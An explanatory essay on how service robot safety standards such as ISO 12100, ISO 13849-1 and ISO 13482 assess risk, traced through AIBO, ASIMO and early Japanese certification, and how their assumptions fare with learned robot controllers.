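# What service robot safety standards assumed about machine autonomy, and why it matters now

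## How a safety standard judges a robot

A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial automation. Service robots carry plates in restaurants, scrub hospital floors, patrol buildings at night and deliver fresh linen to hotel rooms. Most people around them have had no training, and many did not choose to be near a robot. Manufacturers use published safety standards to show that these robots are safe. The main international standard is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014). It covers personal care robots, meaning non-medical service robots that directly improve someone's quality of life. When experts drafted it, manufacturers wrote a robot's behaviour rule by rule. More and more robots now run on learned controllers, which are programs trained on data to choose the robot's actions. This might be a problem because of how engineers use a standard to judge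 a machine.

### Who writes standards, and why manufacturers follow them

A standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to make, test or describe something. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. Its technical committees, which any interested national body may join, draft the standards, and all members vote on the finished drafts. According to the foreword of *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard ISO 12100, ISO publishes a standard only if at least 75 per cent of the members that vote approve it.

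ISO standards are not binding in themselves, but the law can give them force. European machinery law, for example, sets general duties and leaves much of the engineering detail to standards that the European Union lists in its Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows a listed standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements, as IFA (2017), the workplace safety institute of Germany's accident insurers, explains in its guide to machine controls. For some products, the manufacturer may then also carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body examining the design. After an accident, a court deciding whether a design was defective can compare it with the standard as evidence of what the trade had agreed was good practice. Compliance is not a complete defence, and ISO itself warns that a design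 acceptable today may become hard to justify once technology allows an equivalent machine with lower risk.

Machinery standards come in three tiers. Type-A standards give the concepts and principles for all machines, and the relevant one here is ISO 12100. Type-B standards each cover one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard that many machines share, such as safe distances or emergency stop buttons. ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2023), is a type-B standard that covers the parts of a control system that keep people safe. Type-C standards each cover one kind of machine, such as hydraulic presses, paper machines or, in ISO 13482, personal care robots. Where a type-C standard departs from the general ones, the type-C standard takes precedence. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, therefore advises manufacturers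 with a new product to look for a type-C standard first and to work from types A and B if there is none.

Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues wanted to put a small wheeled robot on a working construction site (*From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, 2025). They found no standard that was both specific to mobile robots and usable across different workplaces, so they built their own assessment from the general method.

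### The method of ISO 12100

A waist-high, wheeled column of trays that carries meals from a care home's kitchen to its residents is, for example, a mobile servant robot under ISO 13482. This category covers robots that travel around to serve people by handling objects or exchanging information. The designer must follow the steps of ISO 12100 in a fixed order.

The designer first determines the machine's limits. These include its intended use, as described in the manufacturer's instructions; its foreseeable misuse, which ISO confines to misuse that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour"; and its limits of space and time. For the tray robot, the designer might write that staff load it and residents take their own plates, that it stays on one level floor, that it needs a service every six months, and that the floor will sometimes be wet. Foreseeable misuse would include a resident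 leaning on it like a walking frame or a grandchild climbing onto it. ISO 12100 defines a "task" as something that people do on or near the machine, such as loading, cleaning or repairing it, and has no separate term for a job that the machine works out how to do.

Next the designer identifies the hazards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm means physical injury or damage to health. According to Lundteigen, people who know different sides of the machine usually meet in a workshop and work through a checklist of mechanical, electrical, thermal, noise and other dangers. The tray robot could hit someone, tip over, run over a foot, spill hot soup or catch fire while charging. *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026), a guide to evaluating the safety of AI robots from Japan's AI Safety Institute, covers a similar robot that carries food in restaurants. It lists collisions, tip-overs, children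 who come close without warning, badly generated routes and misread sensors. It also lists customers feeling anxious or intimidated by the robot's conversation, a harm that a checklist of moving parts and hot surfaces would probably miss.

ISO tells designers to assume that any hazard will eventually hurt someone if nobody does anything about it. Every later step works through the hazards on this list one at a time, so a danger that nobody thought of gets no risk estimate and no safeguard.

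For each hazard, the designer then estimates the risk by combining how severe the harm would be with how probable it is. Engineers usually split the probability into three parts: how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could get out of the way. Belzile and colleagues used the same four factors on their construction site. Engineers commonly use a risk graph, a decision tree that turns the four answers into a risk index between 1 and 6. Suppose the tray robot bumps into a resident. A fall in old age can break a hip, so the severity is high. Residents share the corridor with the robot all day, and a person with a walking frame can hardly move aside in time. The risk would be much lower if the same robot bumped into someone in an office full of thirty-year-olds. ISO concedes that any method of estimating risk will give varying results because the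 criteria are subjective.

If the risk is too high, the designer has to reduce it, and the order of the remedies matters:

1. *Inherently safe design* removes the hazard or shrinks it at the source. The tray robot gets rounded edges, a low centre of gravity, lids on the soup bowls and motors that cannot push it faster than a slow walk.
2. *Protective measures* deal with what remains. A laser scanner near the floor detects legs, and a bumper detects contact. Either one triggers a protective stop, an orderly halt of movement made to protect someone.
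3. *Information for use* comes last: warnings, a manual, a chime at corners, training for the staff.

The order reflects how much each remedy depends on people. Making a robot light reduces the harm it can do without anyone having to act, while a warning works only if someone reads it, remembers it and can act on it, which is a lot to expect of people in a care home.

The designer then repeats the process, because a remedy can create a new hazard. For example, a robot carrying soup may brake hard to avoid one resident and spill the soup on another. The aim is to reduce risk as far as practicable. ISO ranks safety over the machine's whole life first, followed by its ability to do its job, ease of use, and cost.

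### Safety functions and performance levels

The protective stop on the tray robot is a safety function, meaning that its failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. The function includes every step: the scanner detects a leg, a logic unit processes the signal, and a switch cuts the drive and applies the brake. If every step works, the robot reaches a safe state, in which it presents no impending hazard.

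ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels, from a to e, for how reliable such a function must be. According to IFA, the designer determines the required level by asking whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often (say, more than once every fifteen minutes) or for long periods, and whether they could still avoid the accident, for instance because the machine moves slowly. Three unfavourable answers lead to level e.

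Each grade corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines a dangerous failure as one that stops a safety function from working when needed or makes it less likely to work. The bands below come from Lundteigen, with the hours converted into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
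|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These long intervals are for a single robot, and a large fleet would have dangerous failures more often. A thousand tray robots that each run twelve hours a day add up to about 4.4 million hours a year. With a protective stop at level d, the fleet would have roughly between one dangerous failure every two years and four a year. Most would hurt nobody, because a resident would also have to be in the way at that moment.

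Designers reach the grade they need through better components, self-tests that catch faults early, and duplication. If two independent channels can each stop the robot, it can still be stopped when a relay in one of them sticks. But overheating or a short circuit can disable both channels at once. IFA describes a points scheme in which designers must score at least 65 out of 100 for countermeasures against such shared failures.

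The safety function may share hardware with the software that runs the robot's ordinary work, but Lundteigen notes that the manufacturer must then demonstrate that this software cannot block or delay the safety function. This condition will matter a good deal for learned robots. If it is met, an engineer can calculate the reliability of the stop without knowing much about how the robot decides which table to visit.

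ISO notes that most of the content and examples in ISO 13849-1 come from stationary machines in factories, and that the standard was written without considering whether mobile machines have special requirements. A performance level describes how well a function works "under foreseeable conditions", so it guarantees nothing about conditions that nobody foresaw.

### Random faults and design errors

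Failure rates suit random failures, which happen when parts wear out or break. For example, a relay contact welds shut, a cable frays, or a sensor stops detecting. Nobody can predict when a part in a particular robot will fail, but the rate across thousands of parts is fairly stable, and engineers can measure it.

A design error, by contrast, is present in every robot of a model from its first day. If the engineers mounted the tray robot's scanner a few centimetres too high, so that its beam passes over wheelchair footrests, every robot of that model will miss them even though nothing has broken. IFA calls such defects systematic faults. They include wrong dimensions, faulty logic and software errors, and IFA says software accounts for a large share. Better relays would not help, nor would a second scanner at the same height. Developers prevent or catch these faults through careful specification,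 reviews, coding rules and tests against the specification, all of which are stricter for higher performance levels.

The vocabulary of ISO 12100 shows how much the method was designed around hardware. The standard defines a failure as the moment when an item stops being able to do what its users require, and a note adds that this concept "does not apply to items consisting of software only". Software does not wear out, so under this definition it cannot fail and can only have been wrong from the start. The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), drops that note and adopts a newer definition of a fault, which includes faults that stem from deficiencies in specification or design.

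### How a robot chooses what to do

Engineers can trace each action of a conventional robot to its source. Some machines only follow fixed routes. Others, which Belzile and colleagues call autonomous mobile robots, use sensors to find a way around obstacles, and the tray robot is one of these. It holds a map of the building. One program compares the scanner's readings with the map to work out the robot's position. A second, the planner, divides the map into small cells, gives each a score that rises near walls and furniture, and searches for the path to the right table with the lowest total score. A third adjusts speed and steering many times a second to keep the robot on the path and clear of people. Written rules above these programs determine where the robot goes. If the trays are empty, it returns to the kitchen, and if the battery is low, it goes to charge. The manufacturer can also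 mark boundaries on the map that the robot may not cross. The combined behaviour can still surprise the robot's makers, but they can then search the logs for the rule, score or sensor reading responsible.

Many robots already use some learned software. For example, a neural network may recognise faces or speech and pass the result to rules written by programmers. In a learned controller, training also produces the part that selects the robot's movements.

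A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. A common way to set these numbers is imitation. People steer a robot by remote control through a job many times, while a computer records the camera images (*o*), the instruction (*l*) and the operator's movement (*a*). For each recorded moment, the network, π, produces its own movement, π(*o*, *l*). A training program then adjusts the numbers little by little to reduce the average gap between the two movements. In the simplest version, it minimises the mean of |π(*o*, *l*) − *a*|². Another way is reinforcement learning, in which the robot, often a simulated one, tries out movements and the program makes high-scoring movements more likely. With either method, nobody writes a rule such as "slow down near a walking frame", so the robot slows down only if the examples or scores led to numbers that make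 it do so.

A vision-language-action model is a learned controller that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs movements. It typically works in a loop:

1. One part of the network turns the camera images into lists of numbers, and another does the same with the words of the instruction.
2. A large central network, which its developers have usually trained beforehand on great quantities of pictures and text, combines the two.
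3. An output stage converts the result into a short run of movements, such as "hand two centimetres forward, close the gripper".
4. The robot carries these out, the cameras take new images, and the loop starts again, often several times a second.

Japan AISI calls a design end-to-end when a single model covers everything from perception to control. The appeal of this design is that it can handle a wide range of requests. If the tray robot had an arm and such a model, a nurse might tell it to clear the table by the window but leave Mrs Ito's tea. The model may manage this even though no programmer foresaw the request, because its training covered tables, windows, tea and many kinds of clearing up.

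Its mistakes are harder to place in the engineers' scheme. If the robot takes the tea, that is not a random failure, because no part has broken. It resembles a design error in that every copy of the model has the same flaw. But there is no faulty line of code to correct, and a different lamp or slightly different wording may make the mistake disappear or return. A failure rate per hour describes such mistakes poorly. So does a review of the specification, because no specification covers what the robot should do with Mrs Ito's tea.

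Safety guidance still lags behind the technology. In July 2026, Japan AISI limited its guide to language models, image recognition and speech recognition, leaving vision-language-action models to later editions. The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is still in force. The draft second edition, which one standards catalogue lists for publication in April 2027, adds the "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence to what designers must consider when identifying hazards.

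That edition contains no guidance on how a machine should make decisions, and it didn't need any. A designer could write down what a hydraulic press was for, list the ways it might crush a hand, and grade the device meant to prevent that. The same procedure worked, with more effort, for a tray robot that followed its map and its rules. What did this method assume about the machine, and how much of that is still true when a learned controller moves the robot?

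## From AIBO and ASIMO to the first international standard

The experts who drafted the first safety standard for service robots based it on the robots they knew. Many of these came from Japan, where an ageing population and a shrinking workforce led the government to want robots in hospitals, offices and homes. AIBO, a toy dog, and ASIMO, a walking humanoid, had made the idea popular. Their makers called both autonomous, though the robots made fewer decisions than the word suggests.

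### AIBO

Sony began selling AIBO, a robot dog, in June 1999. The 3,000 units for Japan cost 250,000 yen each and sold out in about 20 minutes. Sony had chosen a pet partly because of safety. 藤田, 景山 and colleagues (2003), in *エンターテインメントロボットAIBOの開発*, wrote that safety and reliability were major obstacles to useful autonomous robots in the home, and that they avoided these problems by building a robot for entertainment. A toy dog can ignore its ball without harming anyone, so it doesn't need to be as reliable as a robot that fetches medicine.

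Sony (1999) advertised AIBO as a robot that acted on its own judgement and grew through learning. A Sony patent on pet robots, *Robot device and method for controlling the same*, describes one way to build such a robot. The controller first matches sensor signals to a fixed list of situations. A red, round shape in the camera image counts as a ball. A hard press on the head that lasts less than two seconds counts as a scolding, and a gentler, longer one counts as praise. These events raise or lower scores for six emotions and four desires, each between 0 and 100.

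The program then looks up the robot's current state, *i*, and the latest event, *e*, in a table. The table gives the probability *p*(*j* | *i*, *e*) of each possible next state *j*, and the program picks a state at random according to these probabilities. Fujita and colleagues used reinforcement learning to let owners influence these choices. If AIBO has a 30 per cent chance of kicking a ball when it sees one, and its owner praises every kick, that chance might rise to 50 per cent, while the other probabilities fall to keep the total at 100 per cent. Praise would not teach AIBO an action that was missing from the table.

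Growth depended mostly on how often certain events occurred. The patent describes ten sets of behaviour, all stored in the robot's memory beforehand: one for a baby, two for a child, three for a youth and four for an adult. Counters record how often the owner strokes the robot or gives it commands, and how often it plays with its ball. When the total passes a threshold, the controller uses the individual counts to choose a set for the next age. Only some switches are possible, so a "wild" child cannot turn into the calmest kind of youth. The page on the *Child stage* in an AIBO manual accordingly lists a playful, a walking, a talking and a performing type. Another patent application, *Edit device, edit method, and recorded medium*, lists as a drawback of an earlier pet robot that all robots at the same stage did the same things.

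An owner's training therefore selected among behaviours that Sony had prepared. People had made most of the movements by hand in an editing program. The walk had too many interacting settings to tune by hand, so the team used a genetic algorithm, a program that varies candidate solutions and keeps the best. They built the resulting walk into the product, and Sony's engineers could watch it before any robots were sold. Owners could change AIBO after the sale by loading new programs from a memory card, but a person had to write those programs.

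AIBO weighed about 1.6 kilograms and ran on 12.6 watts, so even a bad decision by the robot could do little damage. ISO 13482 later excluded robot toys.

### ASIMO

Honda's ASIMO raised harder questions because it was big enough to hurt someone. According to Honda (2000), the first version was 120 centimetres tall, weighed 43 kilograms and walked at up to 1.6 kilometres an hour. Its computers kept it balanced by predicting its next movement and shifting its centre of gravity in advance. A person using a workstation or portable controller directed its walking and triggered its gestures.

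A year later Honda offered ASIMO for hire. Operators entered a start, a finish and several points in between, and the robot worked out its own footsteps along that route (Honda, 2001). A sensor read marks on the route to correct the drift that builds up over a long walk. Staff monitored the robot from a laptop and could direct it manually from several tens of metres away.

Honda gradually left more of ASIMO's choices to software. The 2004 model compared its surroundings with a map and changed its path when its sensors detected an obstacle, according to Honda (2004). Honda (2007) reported that ASIMO could predict how an oncoming person would move and either step back or keep walking. Honda (2011) announced that ASIMO had advanced from an "automatic machine" to an "autonomous machine", meaning that it could combine data from several sensors, estimate what was happening around it and choose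 its next behaviour without an operator. For example, it could interrupt a presentation to tell a customer that the drinks had arrived. To predict where people would walk over the next few seconds, it used sensors that Honda had installed in the room beforehand.

Honda tested this autonomy in July 2013 at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo. ASIMO was to explain its own features to visitors, judge their reactions and decide how to continue. Honda (2013) stated that the explanations were pre-loaded. During a press demonstration, the robot asked who had a question, mistook raised smartphones for raised hands, and kept repeating its invitation. Naharnet's *Honda's Robot Museum Guide not Yet a People Person* reported that six ceiling sensors helped it find the crowd and that visitors picked their questions on a touch panel. The Independent's *World’s best-loved robot flunks its first proper job*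 reported that museum officials admitted ASIMO could not tell a child from an adult. Satoshi Shigemi, who led Honda's robotics work, said that it could recognise a child waving but not understand what the wave meant.

IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, wrote in 2013 that most of ASIMO's actions were still pre-programmed and that the robot relied heavily on hidden operators, who watched its movements and triggered its responses. Engineers choreographed and monitored its public demonstrations. This was a sensible way to keep audiences safe, but years of successful shows therefore provide little evidence of how the robot would have behaved in a crowd without operators.

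Honda worried that ASIMO might fall over, and its *What We Learned From ASIMO* concluded that a fully autonomous biped that could fall without endangering people still needed long-term research, social consensus and new laws. At the original walking speed, ASIMO's kinetic energy (½*mv*²) was about 4 joules. The 2011 model weighed 48 kilograms and could run at 9 kilometres an hour, which gives 150 joules. If its centre of gravity was about 60 centimetres above the floor, toppling over from a standstill would release up to about 280 joules, nearly twice its kinetic energy when running.

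### The ministry's guidelines

The 2005 World Exposition in Aichi showed about a hundred kinds of service robot, most of them still in development. *Consideration on safety for emerging technology* (Kabe, Tanaka and colleagues, 2009) described the safety problem that the organisers faced. Factories protected workers by putting robots behind guards and cutting the power when someone opened the gate. Neither method suits a robot that works among people, so a new principle of "co-existence" was needed. A committee wrote a guideline for the exhibition based on the general machinery standards. No robot accidents were reported, although exhibitors managed the remaining risks at every stand.

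In May 2006, The Japan Times reported that the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) was planning rules for robots in everyday use. Manufacturers would have to install plenty of sensors so that robots rarely ran into people, use soft, light materials so that collisions did no harm, and add emergency shut-off buttons. METI also considered creating an insurance scheme for accidents and an independent body to test robots. The three technical measures deal with a robot that moves into someone or does not stop. They would work whether or not the robot had a good reason to move, which made them practical for a ministry that had to cover cleaning, guard and nursing robots at once.

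METI had hoped to finish the rules by the end of 2006, but they were still in draft in April 2007. According to UPI's *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots* (2007), the draft defined risk by probability and severity, essentially as ISO 12100 does. It also called for every advanced robot to log the injuries it caused, and for a panel of industrialists, academics, officials and lawyers to develop stricter measures.

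METI issued the final guidelines in July 2007, with duties for manufacturers, sellers and users. Takahashi (2007), then director of the ministry's industrial machinery division, had explained the reasoning earlier that year. He argued that the discussion of safety had to start from users who accept some risk in return for some benefit, because there was no point in discussing the safety of a useless robot that nobody used. Manufacturers had to reduce the risk in the design as far as they could and add failsafe measures for what was left. No product would be free of risk, so the government also had to study who would be responsible under product liability law after an accident. Takahashi expected leasing and rental companies to handle many of the robots, so the machines would return to their makers regularly. He also planned a safety centre to collect data and examples of problems.

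Takahashi defined a robot as an intelligent mechanical system with sensors, control and drives. He advised sellers to limit a robot's work to the field that suited it best, as the makers of office-cleaning robots had done. A narrow job also makes the robot's intended use easy to state.

Newspapers compared the guidelines with the Three Laws of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov introduced in a 1942 story. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. The comparison was easy to make because both put human safety first, and UPI wrote of keeping robots "on their best behavior". But an Asimov robot has to understand what harm is and work out which of its actions would cause it. METI addressed its rules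 to companies, which could meet them by fitting a robot with a bumper, a foam cover and a red emergency stop button.

### How seven manufacturers argued that their robots were safe

The most detailed record of safety practice from this period comes from the Safety Engineering Laboratory, a non-profit that safety professionals founded in Tokyo in 2002. It examined the exhibition robots, and in 2005 it received its first request to certify a service robot, the home robot wakamaru. Kabe and colleagues described seven more robots that were going through its certification procedure in 2007.

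| Manufacturer and robot | Job | Weight | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu, enon | Communicating with visitors | 50 kg | Public spaces |
| ALSOK, Reborg-Q | Guarding and guiding | 90 kg | Public spaces |
| Fuji Heavy Industries, Robohiter | Cleaning | 135 kg | Buildings |
| Tsumura, unnamed | Medical transport | Not yet fixed | Factories |
| Matsushita, unnamed | Medical transport | 120 kg | Factories |
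| Asante, unnamed | Looking for harmful insects | 4.4 kg | Private houses |
| Daiwa House, unnamed | Looking for harmful insects | Not given | Private houses |

Each manufacturer submitted a file with the intended use, drawings, risk assessment, test records and manual. A few members of a ten-person safety committee studied the file and watched the robot run, and then the full committee decided. The laboratory thought that ordinary certification, with reports from accredited test houses, would be too heavy a burden for such a young industry.

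Its criteria came partly from American accident law. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of injury, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If *B* > *P* × *L*, leaving out the precaution is not negligent. Suppose a safety circuit costs 50,000 yen per robot and would prevent an injury causing a 10 million yen loss in one robot out of a thousand. The expected saving is 10,000 yen per robot, so under this rule the manufacturer may leave the circuit out.

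The laboratory combined this rule with a British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. If the remaining risk is above an upper limit, the manufacturer has to abandon the design. If it is low enough to be broadly acceptable, no more work is necessary. In the upper part of the region in between, a risk is tolerable only if reducing it further is impracticable or would cost far more than the improvement is worth. In the lower part, a risk is tolerable if reducing it further would cost more than the improvement is worth. The laboratory called a hazard in this middle region "critical" if it was significant and the designers could definitely identify it. For each critical hazard, the laboratory asked whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, partly because the answer could help a manufacturer defend itself in court.

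The most telling results came from impact tests with a child-sized crash dummy. The tests used the head injury criterion (HIC), a measure from the car industry. If *a*(*t*) is the acceleration of the head in multiples of gravity, the HIC is the largest value, over any short interval from *t*₁ to *t*₂ (in seconds), of

(*t*₂ − *t*₁) × [average of *a*(*t*) between *t*₁ and *t*₂]^2.5

The exponent gives hard blows much more weight than soft ones. When the moving robot ran into the dummy, the HIC stayed below 10, and the laboratory judged this risk acceptable. It also considered a child who hugs the robot and pulls it over onto themselves. In that case the HIC reached 1,400, which means about seven times the average acceleration of the first collision if the intervals are equally long. Kabe and colleagues noted that life-threatening head injuries become probable above 500, and that the car industry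 sets its limit at 700 or 1,000, depending on the interval.

The laboratory classed this as a critical hazard, with a risk in the upper part of the middle region, meaning undesirable but not intolerable. It recommended that the manufacturer tell users where the robot should not work, such as near staircases. This remedy seems weak because ISO 12100 ranks information for users last among its remedies, and because a child can also hug a robot on a level floor, which the warning would not cover.

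Electronics played a small part in the safety case. The transport and cleaning robots had a failsafe bumper that triggered an emergency stop, but the other control signals in the seven robots were not designed to safety-grade reliability. Meeting IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, would have dominated the cost of production at this stage, and by Hand's formula the manufacturers did not have to pay it. Instead, they restricted where the robots could go. Kabe and colleagues conceded that this made the robots less useful and hoped that mass production would eventually make safer electronics affordable.

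The paper is better evidence of what manufacturers and certifiers worried about than of whether the robots were safe. It contains no accident records from their use, most of the robots were still in development, and the lead author worked for the laboratory that was certifying them. The hazards they listed included a child jumping at the robot, a fall down the stairs, wheels running over the arm or leg of someone lying on the floor, water on the casing, and tipping over. They found no critical hazard in the insect robots, which crawled under floors away from people. The paper says that service robots have "more advanced autonomy" than industrial assistants, but none of the listed hazards starts with a robot choosing the wrong action. One entry concerns machines that change after the sale, because users who remodelled their robots could create risks that nobody could foresee.

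### Tsukuba and ISO 13482

Kabe and colleagues asked for international rules, agreed test methods and many more trained certifiers. Japan set out to provide them through the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state agency that funds industrial research. *Safety of Human Support Robots* (Kusada and Horino, 2007) describes NEDO's work on the safety of such machines in its earlier robot projects. Between 2009 and 2013, NEDO ran a project to bring personal care robots into practical use. The project covered robots controlled mainly by an operator, robots that worked mainly by themselves, robots that people wore and robots that people rode.

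The project's test centre opened in Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo, in 2010, with areas for testing driving, contact between robots and people, mechanical strength and electromagnetic interference. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body, took part in the project. Its Robot Safety Center tested robots with their manufacturers and used the experience in drafting international standards, according to AIST's *Personal Care Robots*. A committee that reads a file and watches a demonstration has to rely on its members' judgement, but a rig that tips a robot over at a set angle should give the same result for anyone who repeats the test. International standards need repeatable tests so that a laboratory in Germany can check a robot from Japan.

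METI had meant its guidelines to reflect international standards from the start, and ISO's work on personal care robots ran alongside the Japanese project. ISO published the resulting standard, ISO 13482, in February 2014. AIST's *New JIS as Safety Standards for Robot Services Established* (2019) says the standard was based on a Japanese proposal. The first products certified were also Japanese. In 2013 the Japan Quality Assurance Organization had used the draft standard to certify Cyberdyne's HAL for living support, a powered suit that detects faint electrical signals on the wearer's skin and supports the movement the wearer is trying to make. In February 2014 it certified Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed half of which detaches to become a wheelchair, so that carers do not have to lift the patient.

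Both products work in close contact with frail people and could injure someone if they failed, so they were serious tests of the new standard. But the wearer of a HAL suit decides when to stand up, and a carer decides when to separate the bed. The certifiers therefore had to assess whether each machine would do what a person wanted without crushing, dropping or overheating anyone, but not whether the machine had chosen a sensible action.

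### JIS Y 1001 and the company that runs the robot

A certificate covers the robot as its manufacturer designed it. The safety of a robot guide in an airport also depends on the company that runs it, which decides where it goes, who watches it and what happens when it blocks a fire exit. Japan addressed the operator's role in 2019 with JIS Y 1001, a national standard for companies that provide services with robots. According to AIST, it was the first standard for a service industry under Japan's revised standardisation law.

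*Requirements for safety management system of robot service using service robots* (2019), the Japanese Standards Association's English edition of JIS Y 1001, begins its introduction with residual risk, the risk that remains after the manufacturer has done its work. The service provider has to manage that risk, which depends on two-way communication with the manufacturer. The manufacturer supplies information for use, and the provider asks about anything unclear and later reports what it has learned about safety in actual operation.

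The rest follows the plan-do-check-act pattern of other management standards. The provider assesses the risks of its own service, sets safety objectives, trains staff, prepares for emergencies, investigates hazardous events and improves its procedures. It also has to consider third parties, such as passers-by. An annex classifies how a planned service can relate to the manufacturer's intended limits on use. For example, if a care home wanted to send its tray robot out at night to check on residents, the provider would need to find out whether the manufacturer had considered that use.

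JIS Y 1001 improved on the practice Kabe and colleagues had described, in which a manufacturer could deal with a critical hazard by putting a warning in the manual. The standard requires an organisation to read the warning, train people to follow it and check that they do. In 2023 ISO published an international standard on the same subject, ISO 31101.

Still, the arrangement works only if an organisation carries it out. An airport or a nursing home can appoint a safety manager and run an internal audit, but a family that buys a robot for its kitchen will do neither. The arrangement also relies on the manufacturer knowing enough about the robot's behaviour to tell the provider what to prepare for.

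### The robots behind the standard

The manufacturers of the robots behind ISO 13482 could usually supply that information. The transport robots carried goods on set rounds, in areas where a limited number of people had special training, and the cleaning robots did nothing but clean. Even ASIMO, with the most ambitious claims to autonomy, followed a map or a course and gave visitors information that Honda had loaded into it. These robots might meet people in unexpected ways, but their makers had chosen their jobs in advance and could state each robot's weight and top speed.

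Japanese officials already saw this changing in February 2015, a year after ISO published the standard. *New Robot Strategy* (2015), from the Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, said that robots were shifting from simple routine tasks to "autonomous" operation with the ability to teach themselves. It credited progress in machine learning, including deep learning, and called for small, flexible robots that could perform many different tasks. It also reported a more cautious view that robots remained far behind people at recognising and coping with varied situations, and that nobody should expect a dramatic leap in the medium term.

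## What ISO 13482 says about robots that decide for themselves

ISO 13482 addresses the risk that a robot will choose the wrong action. When manufacturers identify hazards, the first of eight matters they must consider is the uncertainty of the robot's decisions, and a separate clause deals with wrong decisions. But that clause takes up only about a page of the 2014 text, while the clause on robot motion takes up eight. The standard concentrates on how a robot moves, so much of it applies in the same way whether a programmer wrote the robot's behaviour or a training process produced it.

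### Which robots the standard covers

ISO wrote requirements for three types of personal care robot. One is the mobile servant robot, such as the tray robot in the care home. Another is the physical assistant robot, which supports a person's movements or adds to their strength. Some of these, such as powered suits, are fastened to the body, while others, such as powered walking aids, can be held and let go. The third type is the person carrier robot, which takes people to a destination.

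ISO's *Robotics* (2019), the application guide ISO/TR 23482-2, explains that ISO 13482's three robot types were the most commercialised at the time. It compares mobile servants to butlers, waiters, secretaries and receptionists. A mobile servant may have to decide much more than the other two types. The wearer of a powered suit chooses when to stand up, and a passenger usually chooses where to go, but a butler has to work out what his employer wants.

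The standard does not apply to toys, industrial robots, medical devices, robots that swim or fly, robots for military or "public force" use, or anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres an hour. According to a note in the standard, its principles can still be useful for these machines.

The boundaries often depend on a robot's intended use. According to the guide, a powered suit is a medical robot if it compensates for a patient's disability, but a physical assistant robot if it helps a medical worker move the patient. The manufacturer normally picks one type and states the intended use to match. If a robot serves food and also dispenses medicine to a patient, the manufacturer should consider both the medical and the machinery standards. This works well as long as the manufacturer decides what the robot does. A home robot that follows spoken instructions could cross the boundary whenever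 its owner asks it to sort her pills for the week.

### What counts as autonomy

ISO defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing", without human intervention. A learned controller fits this definition because it works from sensor readings and the robot's current state. The definition does not cover how the robot gets from a sensor reading to an action, or how many actions it can choose from. Its most restrictive word is "intended", and it does not specify whose intention counts, though in machinery standards this is normally the manufacturer's.

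ISO 13482 also distinguishes modes of operation by how much a person intervenes. In manual mode, a person drives the robot with buttons or a joystick. In semi-autonomous mode, the person and the robot share the work, as when a robot corrects its user's path to avoid a collision. In autonomous mode, the robot completes its assigned mission without direct intervention. ISO's example is a servant robot waiting for a command, and the application guide adds tidying up and preparing drinks.

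*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) separates a machine's level of autonomy, which is how far it can work without supervision, from its scope, which is how much it decides. The paper compares a vacuum cleaner that can only find its way around a room and avoid obstacles with one that also schedules its cleaning to avoid disturbing its owner. ISO's modes describe level but not scope. A tray robot that follows a map and a robot that works out what to clear from a table would both be in autonomous mode, although the second can go wrong in far more ways.

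### Five spaces and a stopping distance

The 2014 text is much more specific about where a robot may move. It defines five spaces that a designer can use to describe how the robot should react as someone approaches.

| Space | Definition | For the tray robot |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Everything that the robot's moving parts, arms and loads can sweep through | All the floor it could physically reach |
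| Restricted | The part of the maximum space to which limiting devices confine the robot | Corridors and dining room, with a boundary on its map before the stairs |
| Monitored | The space in which sensors detect people or things that need protection | The scanner's range, plus that of any fixed cameras |
| Safeguarded | The space in which such a detection triggers a safety function | Several metres around it, where it slows down or changes course |
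| Protective stop | The space in which such a detection makes the robot stop | A smaller area close to the robot |

The spaces mostly nest inside one another, though sensors may detect things farther away than the robot can travel. The spaces can grow and shrink as the robot changes speed or shape. The "things that need protection" include people, domestic animals and property, and the robot's intended use determines which animals and property are included.

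Simple mechanics gives the size of the protective stop space. Suppose the tray robot travels at *v* = 0.8 metres a second towards a person who is walking towards it at *w* = 1.6 metres a second. The scanner and brakes take *t* = 0.2 seconds to react, and the robot then slows at *a* = 1 metre per second squared. The stop space must reach at least

*d* = (*v* + *w*)*t* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *wv*/*a*

The gap closes by 0.48 metres during the reaction time. Braking takes 0.8 seconds, in which the robot covers another 0.32 metres and the person another 1.28, for a total of 2.08 metres. If the stop space were exactly this size, the robot would stop just as the person reached it.

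No term in this formula depends on why the robot is moving. The robot needs 2.08 metres whether it is delivering soup, following a faulty map or acting on a learned controller's misreading of an instruction. This makes it much easier to put unpredictable software into a robot, because the engineer only has to make sure that the controller cannot drive the robot faster than 0.8 metres a second or interfere with the scanner or the brake.

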